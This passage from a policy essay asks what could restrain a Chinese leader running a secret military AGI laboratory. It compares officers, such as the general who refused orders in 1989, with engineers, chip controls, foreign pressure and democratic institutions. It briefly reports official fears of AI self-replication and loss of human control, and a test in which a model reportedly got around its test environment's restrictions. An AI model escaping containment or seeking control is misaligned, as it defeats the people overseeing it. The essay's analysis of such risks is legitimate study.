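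The most ambitious civilian document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose third version came out on 14 September 2026. A national cybersecurity standards committee wrote it under the internet regulator's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It has no legal force. Wen Yuheng, a law professor whose television interview appears in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), describes it as a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies, but no civilian regulator is in a position to apply it to the CMC.

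Courts would do little to check those in command. Under a Supreme People's Court opinion on AI liability, someone harmed by generative software has to show that its provider was at fault, not just that harm occurred (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). A person harmed by a secret military model would first have to find out that the model existed.

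Chinese officials worry about AI escaping human control, and say so more directly than many foreigners realise. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this concern through successive versions of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The first, from September 2024, said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The second added that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly. A commentary on the regulator's website said that the principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, treating self-improvement as already under way and calling for vigilance over whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee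 and control.

This fear might be a better check than the rules. Xi does not want to be overthrown by an AI any more than anyone else does, and a leader who takes that possibility seriously is more likely to listen when an engineer asks to halt a run. This is the one danger where his personal interest clearly matches the public's. But the framework's warnings are about an AI acting against its owners, and they don't limit what the owners may tell an obedient AI to do. Officials also sometimes look for the danger abroad. The day before the third version appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in a government outlet that advanced American models posed a risk to Chinese infrastructure.

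A secret laboratory would also escape foreign testing, which is now a check on China's AI companies, though perhaps an unintended one. Foreigners can test Moonshot's models because the company publishes them. According to The Straits Times, the British AI Security Institute found in August 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the restrictions of a test environment. Nobody abroad could discover such behaviour in a model that only the CMC had.

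### The general who refused

The best-documented case of a Chinese officer refusing an order is that of Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, on 18 May 1989. Xu came from hospital to the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region, where his superiors told him to bring 15,000 armed soldiers and a few hundred armoured vehicles into the capital by 20 May to enforce martial law against the demonstrators.

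Historians knew the outline of what followed, but many details came out only at the end of 2025, when somebody leaked a six-hour video of Xu's secret trial. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990. Wu Renhua, a historian who took part in the protests and was one of those who posted the video, said he had checked it carefully. Two other historians saw no reason to doubt it, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025).

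In *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Human Rights in China's English transcript, Xu says that he first asked practical questions, such as which heavy weapons the order covered. He then objected that this was a political movement, with good and bad people mixed together in the streets, so soldiers would have no clear enemy, unlike in a war. He said that if the leaders had to use the army, they should keep it in the suburbs. He proposed that the Politburo, the State Council and the CMC discuss the matter properly, and added that the National People's Congress could too, since the army was now part of the state system. He said he was unwilling to take part. When the generals pressed him to pass the order on, he answered, "Superiors can appoint me, and they can also dismiss me."

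He then passed the order to his political commissar by secure telephone. The next day his fellow officers persuaded him to lead the troops after all, but Yang Shangkun, the vice-chairman of the CMC, had decided the night before to take away his command.

The prosecution claimed that Xu had gone much further by saying that such an order should come from the state and not from the party. Xu denied it. Torigian finds his denial believable because a general of that rank was unlikely to have disputed the party's command of the army, and because the prosecutors had a political reason to stress any mention of the congress. Xu also had an arguable legal defence. A 1980 party rule allowed members to hold back from carrying out a decision in an extreme emergency if carrying it out would immediately cause serious consequences. The court still sentenced him to five years in prison. In 2011 he told a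 Hong Kong newspaper that he had no regrets, and he died in 2021.

Xu's refusal did not stop the 38th Group Army, which shot protesters and bystanders on its way into the city under a new commander. He had expected the unit to go ahead without him, since he told the court that it had to obey even if he would not. His refusal may even have made the operation larger. Jacobs and Buckley (2014), in *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light*, report that it added to the leaders' fear of a split in the army and prompted them to mobilise between 180,000 and 250,000 soldiers.

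Quieter resistance did more. Xu Feng, who commanded a division of another army, learned of the killing while his troops were in the eastern suburbs. He kept them there and pretended that the radio had failed. A soldier who served under him remembered the headquarters calling again and again to ask where the division was. His soldiers never had to decide whether to shoot. (Of course, this too affected only one division.)

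The leaders feared resistance to their orders and took precautions against it. They gave the orders orally and seem to have summoned the generals one at a time, which The New York Times suggests may have been meant to stop them from sharing doubts. They also disconnected many of the special telephones that senior officials used to talk to one another. Yang Shangkun complained on 24 May that some officers thought an order needed three signatures, Deng's, Zhao's and his own. Such a rule would have been a check on the leaders, because Zhao would not have signed.

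Xi told officers that the enemy had not swayed a single soldier in 1989. He probably doesn't believe that, and Torigian thinks Xi's greatest fear is that the army will hesitate in an emergency.

### Whether engineers would take the officers' place

The episode supports a worrying argument that replacing officers with AI would remove the chance that they will refuse orders. Deng needed thousands of officers, and even one who refused caused him trouble. A leader with capable drones and an AGI to direct them would not need the cooperation of a commander like General Xu, and the software would have no way to cut itself off from orders unless someone built one in.

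The leader would still need engineers to build, run and repair the system. He would have to persuade or frighten them instead of generals, and he would know much less about their work than about the generals'. Whether his need for engineers would check his power depends on how easily he could replace them.

As an invented example, suppose that an operation needs 200 officers and that each has a 2 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 98 percent. But if every officer has a deputy who is ready to take over, as happened with Xu, and who is just as likely to refuse, a post fails only if both refuse. The chance of that is 1 in 2,500 for each post, and about 8 percent that it happens in any of the 200. If the operation instead depends on ten engineers whom nobody else can stand in for, each with the same 2 percent chance of refusing, the chance that it stops is 18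 percent, so a few people who can't be replaced can be a stronger check than many who can.

If the leader trains a deputy for each engineer, the figure falls to 0.4 percent. So a leader who wanted to remove this check would train spare engineers, or have the AI maintain itself, well before he needed either. The example also assumes that people decide independently, but in 1989 they did not. Rumours about Xu spread among the troops, and the leaders cut the telephones to stop such rumours. Ten engineers who share an office can decide together in an afternoon, but one security officer can also watch all ten.

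Engineers would have the most leverage while the model was unfinished. A researcher with doubts can recommend another month of tests, and his superiors may be unable to tell caution from obstruction. Once the model works, the leader needs only enough people to keep it running. Xu was frightening because he had an armed force, which engineers lack. If the guards at the laboratory obey Xi, a researcher who refuses can lose his job or his freedom without anyone outside noticing.

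Laboratory staff could try to leave, but officials already stop some AI staff from leaving the country, and a secret laboratory would be stricter. Leaking is more promising, as the exposure of the secret chip-machine project suggests. But the video of Xu's trial took 35 years to appear, and a leak about an AGI laboratory would have to come out within months to be useful. Censors would suppress it in China, so it would mainly inform foreign governments.

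Companies are in a weaker position to resist than their engineers. They own data centres and chips, and their managers can stall for a while by claiming technical problems. But the state can seize equipment more easily than it can take over what a researcher knows, and managers could lose their businesses.

### Limits from outside China

American export controls on chips already slow China's AI companies, and they would slow a secret laboratory too. They would do so even if no one in China knew what the laboratory was doing or had the courage to resist it. But the controls can only delay a project, and they hold back a model for medical research as much as one for crushing dissent. They will matter less as Huawei makes more of its own chips. They also matter most before the model is finished, because running a few copies of a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it.

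Foreign rivals could expose a programme or threaten the people behind it. Satellites can photograph the large building, cooling equipment and power lines that a data centre with 80,000 chips needs, but not what the chips are doing. The Chinese bomb suggests that exposure alone may not change much. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, announced in September 1964 that China might soon test one, and China did so less than three weeks later. Washington had also considered attacking the nuclear sites and decided against it. Rivals can also make matters worse, since a leader who believes that an enemy is about to build AGI has a good excuse to overrule everyone who wants to go slowly.

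International agreements would need a way to verify that China was keeping them. Xi's promises to American presidents about human control have none. At the United Nations in September 2026, a Chinese diplomat urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. But unlike the American company Anthropic, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, according to The Straits Times. China allows developers to hire outside assessors if they wish.

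In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. The treaty did not stop the programme, but it made his account evidence of a broken promise. An AGI agreement might work the same way, and so would depend on an insider like Pasechnik defecting.

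### The same laboratory under objective control

In a democracy whose army follows Huntington's rules, an elected president could set up the same secret laboratory, with a general guarding it.

The army's neutrality provides two of the checks in this country. The general does not owe his career to the president's party, so he has no partisan reason to hide the laboratory from the next president. If the president loses an election and wants to use the AGI to stay in power, the general's duty is to whoever then holds lawful authority. But neutrality does not restrain the president while the president still holds that authority.

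The remaining checks come from civilians. A legislature can withhold money and summon officials, and journalists can tell voters what a worried engineer has told them. Paltiel, drawing on the English jurist A. V. Dicey, thinks the most important check is that a soldier remains subject to ordinary law. A soldier can't escape the legal consequences of an act by pointing to an order, and civilian courts decide how far military law extends, even for what the army did during a crisis. In China, by contrast, military courts must be independent of commanders but obey the party, according to a textbook on military law that Paltiel quotes.

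Secrecy weakens these checks too. Most members of the US Congress did not know they were funding the atomic bomb. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war production, came across the spending but dropped his questions when the secretary of war asked him to. He learned what the money was for after he became president in April 1945. More recently, a secret court for years approved the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' telephone records. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the program in 2013. An appeals court found it unlawful in 2015, and Congress voted to end it the next month.

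A democracy's courts and legislature may know no more about a secret programme than China's do, but they can act once someone leaks it. In the United States, judges and legislators acted on Snowden's leak, though it took them two years and he had to flee the country. A Chinese leaker could reach foreign newspapers, but no Chinese court or legislature would be free to take up the revelations. If AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage within months, even a response within two years might come too late.

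Making the PLA neutral would therefore add only the first two checks, and neither would restrain Xi while he was in office.

### The Chinese checks in order of strength

The order below is a judgement about a secret programme under Xi while he is healthy, and some of the places are close.

| Rank | Check | The most it could do | Last clear case | Reach into a secret programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
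| 1 | Shortage of chips | Delay training | Now | Yes, until China makes enough of its own |
| 2 | Engineers | Delay, refuse or leak | The leak about the chip-making machine, 2025 | Yes, because they work in it |
| 3 | Officers | Refuse or stall | Single commanders in 1989 | Only where the programme still needs them |
| 4 | Politburo and Central Committee | Replace the chairman | 1981 | A few members would know |
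| 5 | Foreign governments and agreements | Expose, threaten or bargain | Advance warning of the 1964 bomb test | They could see a large site but not its purpose |
| 6 | National People's Congress | Remove the chairman | Never | No |
| 7 | Civilian AI rules | Keep a model from the public | Routine, against companies | No |

The chip shortage ranks first because it already exists and secrecy doesn't weaken it. It is a crude check, and anyone who cares more about how China uses AGI than when it gets it could reasonably rank the engineers first. The engineers rank above the officers because they would be harder to replace and would know about the programme from the start. That could change within a few years if AI takes over most of their work.

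The party's other leaders are the hardest check to rank. While Xi is well, they have the legal power to remove him but almost no means of organising to do it. If he had a stroke during a training run, they would immediately become the strongest check, because they would decide who commanded the laboratory next. Foreign governments rank below them because they can only put pressure on the people who decide.

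Neither the congress's powers nor the civilian rules would apply to the laboratory. The congress is still the stronger check because its powers extend to the chairman, and a divided leadership might one day want to use them.
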